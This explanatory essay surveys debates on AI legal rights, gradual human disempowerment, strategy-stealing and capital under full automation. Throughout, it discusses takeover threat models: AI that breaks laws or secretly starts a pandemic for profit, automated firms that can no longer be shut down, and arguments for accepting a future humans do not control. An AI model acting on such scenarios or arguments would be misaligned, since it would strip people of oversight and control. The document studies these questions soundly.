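Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts could enforce that contract, but they could not enforce a promise never to attack, because a successful attack would leave no courts. Each bargain leaves both sides a little better off, and over many years the expected gains from trade become larger than the gains from attacking. Peace is then a stable outcome, though not the only one, since each side would still attack if it expected the other to.

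Salib and Goldstein admit that the argument fails for an AI so powerful that it could win with almost no losses, or so capable that it had no use for human work, and that an AI could use its earnings to reach that point. To prevent this, they suggest attaching duties to the rights, such as duties not to improve itself without human oversight or not to spend money on weapons and political influence.

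Byrnes made a broader objection when he debated Barnett's similar proposal. He argued that an AI that wants paperclips can get more if it can own property, and still more if it can also secretly start a pandemic from which it would profit. Whatever the laws are, the AI will look for chances to break them. Barnett answered that good institutions can make honest trade the better choice for nearly any agent of roughly human ability, whatever it wants. Byrnes thinks human institutions work largely because most people, including most judges and police officers, care about following norms, and that these institutions would be unreliable in a population made up almost entirely of ruthless agents.

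If alignment were solved, a developer would not need to make peace with its own AI system, because it could choose one that didn't want to fight. Most of Salib and Goldstein's case would then no longer apply, although they mention in passing that even perfectly aligned AI could benefit from trading at market prices, which would help it direct scarce resources to where people need them most. Their case would apply again as soon as somebody released AI with aims of its own, because everyone else would have to live with it. Giving AI rights could then be a sensible response to a loss of control that had already begun.

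They would grant the rights as soon as AI systems could use them well, which could be long before anyone knew whether alignment had been solved. They answer the worry that this would be hard to undo by arguing that people would unite against the systems after a frightening event, such as a failed takeover. That is plausible if such an event happens, but law-abiding systems that slowly grew rich would never cause one.

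*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a more cautious arrangement called an "A-corp", which is a company that humans own and AI runs. The AI managers would have good reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because a company whose managers worked against one another would soon run out of money. The surviving companies would therefore tend to pursue their managers' goals. If alignment were solved, a company's owner could choose those goals, and she could always take out the profits and close the company.

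Arbel and colleagues present this as a way to hold AI accountable, and treat what AI deserves as a separate question. The scheme might make it harder to free an AI. Every A-corp would need an identifiable human owner, and businesses would have to check an AI's credentials before dealing with it, so an AI without an owner would struggle to buy computing time. Arbel and colleagues answer the objection that A-corps could slowly take over the economy by arguing that the profits from automation will go to somebody anyway, perhaps to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and voters could ban them from critical industries. This reply holds only if governments would still do what voters wanted.

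### How strong the pressure is

Many people say they would support rights for AI that could feel. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed surveys of 3,500 American adults from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, about one in five believed that some existing AI systems were sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. But 69% supported banning sentient AI altogether. Moral concern can therefore lead people to oppose creating AI that might deserve freedom, and if they prevented its creation, there would be no such AI to free.

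*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave a 30% chance. More people supported protecting the welfare of such systems than opposed it, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. The treatment of animals suggests that even strong support may change little. Salib and Goldstein observe that many animals can suffer, yet factory farming is legal and common, and many consumers will pay only a little to prevent that suffering.

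The law has mostly moved against legal personhood for AI. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny it. Other places have been slightly more open. Arbel and colleagues note that Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that people govern through software, and that in 2017 the European Parliament suggested a category of "electronic persons" who could be liable for damage. A ban on personhood makes it harder for a freed AI to own anything in its own name, but people could still build an AI with aims of its own and hold property on its behalf.

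Among developers, Anthropic has gone furthest in treating the welfare of its systems as a practical question. In August 2025 it let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, the numbers that store what a model has learned, for as long as the company exists. It also promised to ask models about their preferences before retiring them, but did not commit to acting on the answers. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic treats the model's moral status as an open question, but asks Claude not to undermine human oversight and advises great caution about giving AI power that people can't take back. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that developers should avoid building AI that even seems conscious.

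None of these measures gives a system aims of its own or the means to pursue them. A model that can leave an abusive conversation still works for Anthropic the rest of the time. The measures show that a company can act on moral concern while keeping control, which is some evidence against the idea that such concern naturally leads people to free AI systems.

This is weak evidence against Byrnes's prediction, however, because a few people with a capable model could make it come true without the support of a majority or a company. Arbel and colleagues mention that volunteers have already removed most of the safeguards from a model that OpenAI released to the public. The volunteers needed nobody's permission, though they did not give the model goals of its own, and it was far too weak to have done much with them.

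## The case that institutions would stop answering to people

Both of the cases so far depend on somebody releasing AI with aims of its own. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody did that. Governments and markets mostly serve people today, and Kulveit and colleagues think this is largely because neither can run without people. If AI ran them instead, that reason would disappear, even if the AI followed instructions faithfully.

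The argument consists of six claims:

1. The large systems that shape people's lives, such as economies and governments, broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems rely on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
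4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make a failure in another worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

Implicit influence is the most original idea here and also the hardest to notice, because every society has had it. A medieval king might have cared nothing for his peasants, who had no vote, but if he let them starve he had no harvest and no army. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what a ruler or a company would do if AI could do the work that people do now.

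### Work, attention and consent

Most people earn their living by working, and by spending what they earn, they decide what firms produce. Employees also have some say over how a firm behaves, since they can quit, strike or tell a newspaper what they have seen. If AI does the same work for less, wages fall and employees lose their jobs. Firms still produce what customers will pay for, but more of the money now belongs to the owners of AI and to other firms. Managers also hand decisions about investment and purchasing to AI, for the reason shown in the example of the two firms.

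People could grow richer for years while institutions stopped answering to them. Someone whose income doubles in an economy that grows a hundredfold has lost influence without becoming poor. Survival is at risk only if AI-run industry eventually outbids people for land and energy. One critic of the paper pointed out that feeding everybody costs only about 1% of the world's output, and that this fraction would shrink as output grew. But people with no income would still depend on someone else being willing to pay.

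Culture also depends on people, because songs, religions and political ideas spread when people make them, pay attention to them and pass them on. An idea that ruins everyone who believes it therefore tends to run out of believers. AI can already write the material, choose who sees it and keep people company while they watch. Ideas could then spread because they hold attention, or because AI systems pass them to one another, and their spread would depend less on how their believers fare. Another critic accepted that AI would produce better-targeted entertainment and AI friends, but didn't see how this would leave everybody deceived about the state of the world. That seems right, at least for people who want facts, because they would also have AI that could check facts for them.

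A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and it needs most other people to tolerate it. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to keep formally making the decisions while relying increasingly on AI to determine which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. A government that wants to crush a protest also needs police and soldiers willing to do it, and soldiers have sometimes refused. An AI security force with perfect intent alignment would not refuse its commander unless somebody had designed it to, so solved alignment would remove a check that people now have on their rulers.

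### A state that no longer taxes wages

Tax is the easiest part of this argument to put into numbers. In a hypothetical country that taxes all income at 30%, wages make up 60% of output before AI. Afterwards the economy is three times as large, but wages have fallen to a quarter of what they were.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Profits | 40 | 285 |
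| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Revenue lost if wages fall by a tenth | 6% | 0.5% |

Suppose the government neglects its schools and hospitals, and workers become 10% less productive and earn 10% less. Before AI, this would cost the government 6% of its revenue. After AI, it would cost 0.5%. The government's financial reason to keep its people healthy and skilled would be one-twelfth as strong, even though it would have three times as much to spend on them.

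Workers used to take home 42 after tax and now take home 10.5, and the government could afford to make up the whole difference with 35% of its revenue. But most of people's income would then depend on the government choosing to pay it, and they would have lost the bargaining power that came with earning it. Kulveit and colleagues predict that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented.

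States funded by AI have been compared to rentier states, which live on income from something like oil and so have less need to bargain with taxpayers. Many rentier states are autocracies. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a firm democracy when it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the incentives that helped to build them. But Norway's example is less reassuring when applied to AI, because the Norwegian state still needs its people as teachers, judges and soldiers, and AI could replace their work as well as their taxes.

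The table also doesn't show who receives the 285 in profits. If most citizens own shares in the companies that run the AI, they have an income that doesn't depend on the government's goodwill, and the government still has a reason to care whether they prosper. If a few hundred people own nearly everything, the government will listen to them. So the example shows how people who live on wages could lose influence over the state, but it gives no reason to think owners would.

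### How a repair in one place strains another

Each remedy for falling wages relies on some other institution that is under the same pressure. If the state paid everyone an income, people would need it to go on serving them just when it had stopped needing them. They could protect themselves by voting if voters still understood what was going on and agreed on what to do about it, which depends on culture. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and to grow richer still from the favourable laws they win.

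Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests how the damage might become permanent. Governments already favour visible emergencies over slow dangers, and AI that selects news for the attention it attracts would make this worse. Governments would keep moving staff who can plan decades ahead to the latest crisis until those staff left, and eventually nobody in the office could challenge an AI system's recommendation. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from observing any government, so they are no use as a forecast, though the account of how governments lose their planners is believable without them.

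Links between institutions can also help. Legislatures have broken up monopolies, and newspapers have brought down corrupt officials. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In Jedlička's view, they treat technology as driving history and people as onlookers, so that society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real societies divide and fight, and Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and fortunes depend on the industry, facing a resistance movement of people it has displaced, many of them skilled professionals who know how to organise. The struggle would also go differently in the European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, than in China or the United States.

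Jedlička proposes that fear or hope about advanced AI could change how it develops before it arrives. A bank that people wrongly believe to be failing will fail if they all withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect or stop its development. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

This is a useful corrective to any account in which nobody objects, but it is a weaker reason to expect the objectors to win. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, among other historical examples, and concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Resistance also usually works because institutions depend on the people resisting, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to disappear. When Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023,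 partly over AI, they had leverage because the studios still needed writers. They would have had none if the studios hadn't needed their work.

Timing therefore matters a lot, because people have the most leverage while AI still can't do their jobs, which is also when the harm is hardest to prove. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't deal with these problems as they emerge, and guesses that this kind of danger is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Waiting would work if the problem became clear while people still had influence through wages, votes and strikes, but much less well if the first unmistakable sign were a government that had stopped responding to them. Jedlička accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that rulers might suppress the unrest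 and come out stronger.

### Two forerunners

Christiano described a slow loss of control of this sort in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning makes it easy to train a system to improve whatever people can measure, which often differs from what they care about. For instance, a police force can use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any crime. Christiano feared that society would increasingly rely on such measures to guide it, until human reasoning could no longer compete with systems that had learned to produce good numbers. If alignment were solved, a developer could give the system the real goal instead. This danger would then remain only where somebody preferred the measure, such as a police chief who had a target to meet.

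In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published a story called the "production web", which he later developed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the story, companies automate their management one after another. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, and mines, factories and builders form a loop that can keep growing without human workers or customers. This happens too fast for the boards to tell whether it's doing harm. By the time people are sure that it is, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't shut them down. Although nobody in the story wanted this outcome, the companies go on using up things that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.

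Christiano responded that somebody's AI must have failed them. If the owners' AI systems had really been trying to help, they would have warned the owners and found a way out. Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* have since developed this response into the main objection to the paper.

### Wouldn't people just ask?

In the online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that people with intent-aligned AI would ask it what would happen under various ways of running a company or a country. If it predicted that an arrangement would leave all humans powerless, they would choose a different one. The critic thought plain selfishness would be enough for this, without wisdom or cooperation, because shareholders and politicians want to keep their own power. Shareholders could let AI make every decision in a company as long as they still got to spend the profits.

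A defender of the paper replied that an honest adviser might tell its principal that it can build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. A principal who expects to fail otherwise may well accept the gamble. Thorough checking would also be very expensive, so people who settled for a system that seemed aligned would get ahead of people who insisted on proof.

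How bad this is depends on how often people have to take the risk. If each generation of AI has a 90% chance of passing on its principal's aims, the aims have about a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of surviving seven generations and about a 12% chance of surviving 20. But if each aligned generation is good enough at alignment research to halve the risk for the next one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the aims have about an 81% chance of surviving forever. The two disagreed on this point. The defender expected safety to keep requiring sacrifices at every step, while the critic thought that a single sacrifice, a delay near the start, might be enough.

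The critic also estimated the effect of such a delay. In the critic's example, one developer cares about human control, its only rival doesn't, and the careful one is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If the careful developer spends a month on safety, it still finishes first a third of the time. If that month gives it an even chance of solving alignment, it wins with human control intact one time in six, compared with one in two if it could solve alignment without any delay. But as the critic said, this example is about the less careful developer winning a race and has little to do with institutions ceasing to answer to people.

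The defender's reply also partly drops the assumption that alignment is solved. A developer who could reliably choose an AI system's aims wouldn't face a 10% chance of getting them wrong, and the defender did say that the imperfect case was more realistic and interesting. The reply is a good reason to doubt that alignment will stay solved under competition, but it doesn't show that people would lose control if alignment did stay solved.

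A better answer, given by one of the paper's supporters in another exchange about it, is that AI inside an institution would serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. British officials, for example, do many things in the King's name without asking him. The critic agreed that aligning every AI system to something like a charity's mission statement would be dangerous, but expected people to have AI that worked for them personally.

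Still, there are good reasons to build the institutional sort. Few citizens would want the tax authority's AI to be personally loyal to the authority's director, who could use it to grab power. They would want it to follow the law and the authority's official purpose. That protects them against an ambitious director, but it also means the director can't simply tell the system to stop when the official purpose conflicts with the public interest. A sensible designer could let a court or a legislature correct the system, but that would work only if the people there still understood what they were correcting.

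Another commenter doubted that people would act on good advice. An AI that serves someone's preferences has to deal with conflicts among them. A man may want to be safe in twenty years and also want not to think about anything upsetting today. If his assistant respects the second wish and he is later harmed, it will still have followed one of his preferences. A developer could build an assistant that gives more weight to what people would want on reflection. The commenter thought this would help, but noted that people who don't want to hear hard truths would be the ones deciding whether to buy it, and that an assistant that deliberately makes its user wiser has taken some control away from the user.

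The critics have identified a real gap in the sixth claim. The paper explains why people who live on wages could lose their influence, but it gives much less explanation of why owners would lose theirs. One critic asked for a simple story, plausible at each step, that ends with AI spreading values no human endorses instead of with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians in charge. Critch's production web comes closest, but it requires owners to keep missing or ignoring a warning that aligned AI could give them. However, the objection gives only owners a reason to expect to keep their influence. If a few owners kept control and supported everyone else, humans would still be in control, even though nearly all people had lost it. The main critic, asked about such a world, said the typical person shouldn't find it reassuring.

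### Evidence from conversations

Nobody has observed an institution go through all this, but there is some evidence about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the conversations. In a check on a smaller set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

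The study calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. Transcripts rarely show a person's real values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, an AI that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. A user who has an AI write every message to his girlfriend, and sends them as written, has handed over actions that ought to express his own values.

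Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because people who regret following an AI's advice don't always return to say so.

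These rates are weak evidence about whether institutions would stop answering to people. By the study's definition, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is fully empowered, and so is a citizen who sees clearly that his government no longer needs him. Someone who believes conspiracy theories that an AI has endorsed would count as disempowered, yet still has a vote and a salary. The data also come from consumer chats, whereas a bank or a ministry would hand over its decisions through its internal systems. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and that if those teams' work reflects the members' real values less well, important work could drift away from what people want. That might happen, but single conversations can't test it.

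In the study, users who rated their conversations gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Such conversations also became more common among those rated between late 2024 and late 2025, although this may only reflect a change in who was sending ratings. If alignment were solved, a company could build an adviser that told people plainly when they were giving away too much control, but it would have to sell that adviser to customers who might prefer a more agreeable one.

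## The case that human values could keep their share of influence

The critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* expected owners to keep their influence because their AI would work for them. In a more ambitious version of this view, such as Carlsmith's picture of personal AI assistants, human values in general could keep their influence even if human labour became worthless. Take a retired nurse who owns some shares. She can't compete through her own work, but her AI can choose investments, guard her accounts against theft, and join other small shareholders' AI in voting out a bad board. She contributes only her savings and her wishes, and her wishes keep their share of influence if her savings grow as fast as everyone else's.

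### Copying a rival's strategy

In a board game such as Hex, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could use it too. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies this idea to AI. It assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that people can decide later what to do with the influence, since they don't yet know what they will want. For example, if the unaligned AI buys land and builds power stations, the humans' AI does the same, and the two differ only in what they finally use those resources for.

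The AI researcher Wei Dai objected that this sounded more like a goal than something to assume. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, and agreed that the goal needed a better name. Wei Dai also pointed out that people could keep their share of influence and still get a bad outcome, depending on what they do with it.

The argument from symmetry comes from a theorem that Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a fixed total among the players, treating them all alike. Suppose one coalition has 90 players and its rival has 10. The large coalition can split into nine groups of ten, each independently using the rival's strategy. All ten groups are then in the same position, so each can expect a tenth of the total, and the large coalition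 can expect 90%. It doesn't have to be better coordinated than its rival, because its nine groups act separately.

Only a majority gets this guarantee. Taylor also describes a game in which the players who choose the most popular action share everything. A majority that secretly agrees on a random action can take nearly everything, so a coalition with 10% of the players can't count on getting 10% of the total. The symmetry argument therefore protects human values only while people and their AI hold most of the world's resources.

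A majority can get slightly less than its proportional share if it doesn't divide evenly into groups of its rival's size. Suppose five people each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour share $5. If two allies split up, one choosing red and the other blue, the other three can get at most $2.50 between them, although they are 60% of the players. The loss is smaller for large majorities. A coalition with 85% of the players can still guarantee itself about 83% of the total.

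### Ninety against ten

Suppose that people own 90% of the world's resources, managed by aligned AI, and a rival AI that nobody controls owns the other 10%. Both follow the same strategy, and their holdings grow at the same annual rate g. After t years, people have 90(1 + g)ᵗ and the rival has 10(1 + g)ᵗ. The growth factor cancels out, so the shares stay at 90% and 10% whether the economy grows by 3% a year or 300%.

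This requires returns to be proportional to resources. If people started with 90% of the world's resources and earned 10% a year on millions of small accounts, while the rival earned 12% on one large fund, people's share would fall to about 79% after 50 years and 60% after 100. They could prevent this by pooling their accounts. If larger funds always earned higher rates of return, the pool would grow faster than the rival's fund.

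People must also be able to turn what they own into whatever the rival is using. If half their wealth were in houses that never gained value, while everything else grew at the same rate, their share would gradually fall to about 82% and stay there. They could lose much more if the rival had something that nobody could buy or reproduce, such as a secret method of making AI more capable. Taylor mentions the related problem that the best way to gather resources depends on where one starts. People would have to adapt the rival's strategy to their own circumstances, and she knows of no general way to define such an adaptation.

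A decisive first move would change the example more drastically. Suppose that whoever attacks first takes everything, and that the nine human groups and the rival are all equally likely to do so. People still have an expected share of 90%, but this is now a 90% chance of everything and a 10% chance of nothing. Even if a human group wins, it rules the other eight. And if all the human groups refuse to attack first, the rival can take everything, even though they had the same strategy available.

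### The exceptions

Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail. Solving alignment would remove the one that worries him most but leave most of the others.

| Possible failure | Why people might not match the rival | If alignment is solved |
|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to align | Powerful AI serves the rival's aims but not theirs | No longer a problem |
| Organisations don't serve their members | Companies and governments may waste or misuse people's resources | Partly remains |
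| Values change between generations | An AI may keep its aims while people's descendants reject theirs | Remains if people object to the change |
| Humans are fragile | A plague could kill them without harming the rival | Remains, but AI could help defend them |
| Persuasion favours some values | The rival may change people's minds more easily than they change its aims | Remains, but AI could warn them |
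| Bargaining rewards threats | A small group can threaten to ruin everything unless it gets more | Remains |
| Recklessness pays | The rival accepts risks of catastrophe that people refuse | Remains |
| Some agents coordinate more easily | AI systems with simple, explicit aims may find it easier to agree | Remains, but AI could help people agree |
| People want other things too | They spend resources on the present that the rival invests | Remains |

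He also mentions possible effects involving simulated civilisations, but has no particular reason to think the assumption would fail there.

Some of these exceptions would reduce people's share by only a limited amount. If protecting human bodies lowered people's growth from 10% a year to 9%, their share would still be about 85% after 50 years. But a credible threat to kill everyone might force people to give up far more than they would ever spend on defence. The danger also depends on how willing a rival is to make such threats, and the extreme case is an AI that values growth for its own sake.

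Spending on the present could also greatly reduce people's share. If people spent half their income while the rival reinvested all of its own, their share would fall from 90% to about 47% after 50 years. Christiano thinks of this as a one-time advantage for the rival, because one can count only the resources that people devote to the long run. That works if people permanently invest some of their wealth. If they invested a third of it, reinvested all the returns, and spent all the income from the rest, their share would fall towards 75% but no further. Wei Dai thought even a one-time loss could be serious, because people might later wish they had cared more about the long run.

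In the discussion below the post, Christiano added a failure that solving alignment would not prevent. People might understand alignment perfectly well and still give their resources to an AI with other aims because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". If people in the example gave away a third of their wealth in this way, their share would fall to 60%, because the other side would gain what they lost. If they instead left that third unused, they would still have about 86% of the resources in use. Strategy-stealing can therefore help people resist a rival AI, but it doesn't protect them from other people who choose to strengthen it.

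### Owners who know what they want

Wei Dai's objection to the idea of strategy-stealing was that an investor can't copy a strategy she doesn't understand, and that an AI that respects her mistakes will do worse than one that ignores them. Christiano replied that she wouldn't have to understand each step. She could tell her AI to make money while keeping her in control of the company and its profits, and the AI would know as much as a rival about which resources were worth having. Wei Dai answered that Christiano seemed to rely on narrow instructions when arguing that AI would be safe, and much broader ones when arguing that it could compete.

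Solving alignment strengthens Christiano's reply, because the AI could be trying to follow the broad instruction exactly as the person who gave it intended. But she still needs some idea of what being in control would involve, and the AI and every successor it builds must stay loyal to her.

A harder problem is that others may be able to change what she wants. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, compares people dealing with much more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents. The parents can usually change her preferences without trickery, just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. Kulveit suggests that people might need laws to protect their minds from some kinds of interference, much as the law partly protects children. A loyal AI could help by telling its owner when somebody tries to manipulate her. But she would have to decide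 how much protection she wanted, and too much would stop her from learning that she had been wrong.

### Capital when machines do the work

Economists have begun to study what would happen to wealth if machines could replace people at every kind of work. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from Thomas Piketty's argument that the rich grow steadily richer because they save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. If a workshop keeps buying hammers, it eventually runs out of workers to use them, so each new hammer earns less and the workers become more valuable. In developed countries, this effect has helped to keep the share of income that goes to owners of capital (such as machines, buildings and companies) between 20% and 40%.

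Robots that need no workers would remove this limit. Each new robot would stay useful however many there were, and nearly all income would eventually go to the robots' owners. This supports the optimistic view in one respect, because people who owned robots would receive that income without working. It also means that whoever owned the robots would have most of the economic power.

Ownership is already very unequal. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel point out that almost no asset would gain less from automation than a cheap house. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, if one person has everything. For American incomes it is 0.42. Trammell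 and Patel suggest that it could reach about 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone then saved and invested equally well. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

In practice, some people would save more than others. Trammell and Patel expect the world eventually to belong to those who started out richest, saved the most, took the right amount of risk, and stopped their heirs from spending the money. The right amount of risk is roughly the amount given by the Kelly rule. Under that rule, someone offered a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise would stake a fifth of their wealth each time. Staking everything gives a higher average result, but leaves only a 0.6% chance of having any money after ten rounds. If investors have the same opportunities and save at the same rate, those who follow something like the Kelly rule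 will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

Humans could keep all the world's capital while most human values lost their influence. The owners might be a few patient families and charitable trusts, some following instructions from founders who died centuries earlier.

### Who would enforce ownership

Ownership of a company's shares is usually recorded in a database. Kulveit observes that this record has value only while a state is able and willing to enforce it. Communist and colonial governments have taken property from people whose ownership was well documented. Any forecast that assumes secure property therefore also depends on assumptions about who governs.

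*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) raises a different objection, that humans might live well as a class of owners but wouldn't do so by default in a competitive AI economy. Kulveit, who finds the argument convincing, explained in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that rapid change creates new kinds of capital that the old owners don't hold. Investors can't solve this by buying a little of everything, because outsiders can't tell what the new assets are worth, and AI systems will know more than people do. Kulveit expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

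If alignment were solved, this second objection would be much weaker. A human investor's AI could know as much about the new assets as anyone else's, so she would fall behind only if she ignored its advice or couldn't buy what it recommended. Access could be a problem for small investors. Trammell and Patel report that the share of American corporate capital held by private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and large investors usually find it much easier to buy into such firms. But unequal access would mostly shift wealth from poor people to rich ones, unless an independent AI was among the large investors.

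One commenter on *On owning galaxies* thought property might well survive if AI systems kept following their published rules, which tell them to obey the law. The commenter argued that a chief executive who wanted to rewrite those rules in his own favour would have to get past his own staff, shareholders and the government, and that the people in charge would be rich and so have good reason to keep money valuable. Another commenter replied that new elites often displace old ones when technology changes, as industrial capitalists displaced the aristocracy. Someone else asked what would stop a whole company from turning its AI against everyone outside it.

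These replies give shareholders good reason to worry, but the new rulers they describe are still human. Human values as a whole would lose influence only if an AI with its own aims controlled enforcement or could overpower whoever did. The 90% in the example must include a similar share of the world's police and military power, because if an independent AI ran the army, people who owned 90% of the wealth would keep only what that AI allowed.

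### People with nothing to invest

If influence follows capital, strategy-stealing doesn't help a person who has no capital. Even if her AI could copy a billionaire's investment strategy perfectly, it would have no money to invest. Trammell and Patel say that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. In the past, such people could save from their wages and invest, but they could no longer do this if their wages became negligible.

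Poor countries would face a similar problem. Over the past 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, largely because imported machines and methods made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end once machines no longer need workers, so that income per person would depend mainly on how much capital each country started with. Natural resources would help little at first, because they earn only about 5% of the world's income.

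People without capital would therefore depend on other people's generosity or on governments. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals by how much control they would give citizens. A basic income pays them cash but gives them no say over companies except as voters in elections. A sovereign wealth fund lets the state own shares on their behalf. Universal basic capital gives them their own shares, with any dividends and voting rights, possibly with limits on selling. At the extreme, each citizen could have a switch that shut down some of the machines, rather like going on strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that such switches could be very dangerous if badly designed.

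They also warn against assuming that governments must abandon people whose work has no value, since every developed country already supports many elderly and disabled people. That is encouraging, but taxpayers may accept this partly because they expect to grow old and have elderly parents. It is less clear that the owners of the machines would be as willing to support a group they would never join.

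Giving people capital once might not be enough to preserve their influence. Suppose people who had nothing received 20% of all capital and spent everything it earned, while the other owners' capital grew by 5% a year. The recipients' income would stay the same, but their share of capital would fall to about 2% after 50 years. To keep their share, they would have to reinvest some of their income, or the government would have to keep transferring capital to them.

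Repeated transfers would probably require a tax on capital, and Trammell and Patel think only a global tax that rises with wealth could keep inequality in check. Redistribution would be easier than it is now in one way, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. But investors could move their money to countries with lower taxes. If capital doubled every year, an investor who began with equal amounts in two countries could have twice as much in the low-tax one within a year by choosing where to put the new investment. A country that attracted enough capital might also become too powerful for the others to punish.

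## The case for accepting a future that humans do not control

People who want to preserve humans' share of influence, whether by strategy-stealing or by giving everyone some capital, assume that losing it would be a serious loss. Several well-known thinkers disagree. Matthew Barnett thinks humans could lose control and still live well. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, thinks AI would be a successor to be proud of. Robin Hanson thinks every generation loses control of the future to descendants with different values, and that AI systems would be the next descendants.

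Discussions of this subject often treat three separate claims as one: that humans will lose control, that the result will be bad, and that trying to prevent it would be worse. Someone could be certain that AI will take over and that this will be terrible, while someone else could think a takeover would be harmless but easy to prevent. Byrnes thinks autonomous AI will probably take over, strongly dislikes the idea, and suspects that the alternatives may be worse or impossible.

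### Losing control without getting poorer

Barnett distinguishes violent disempowerment from peaceful disempowerment, in which humans' share of wealth, prestige and decision-making falls, perhaps to a very low level, while humans and AI still live together under law. He sets demanding conditions for calling it peaceful. AI systems must not steal people's wealth or subvert the law until people have no rights. They also must not heat the atmosphere until humans can't survive, even as a side effect.

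Barnett compares humans to the landowning aristocracy. Aristocrats dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution, then lost most of their relative power over the next century or two. Many still did well, because most of the new wealth didn't come at their expense. Some invested in industry, and others kept what they had. Barnett thinks humans could similarly profit from an economy that AI runs, or upgrade their minds by moving them onto computers. If humans' share of the world's wealth fell from 100% to 1% while total wealth grew a thousandfold, humans would be ten times as rich as before.

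But the comparison with aristocrats doesn't explain who would protect humans' 1%. Barnett admits that people sometimes turned violently on the aristocrats, and the French and Russian nobility lost much more than their relative standing. Britain's landowners fared better, partly because they kept seats in Parliament and their children could marry into industrial families. Humans could not join the new ruling class so easily, unless moving minds onto computers turned out to work.

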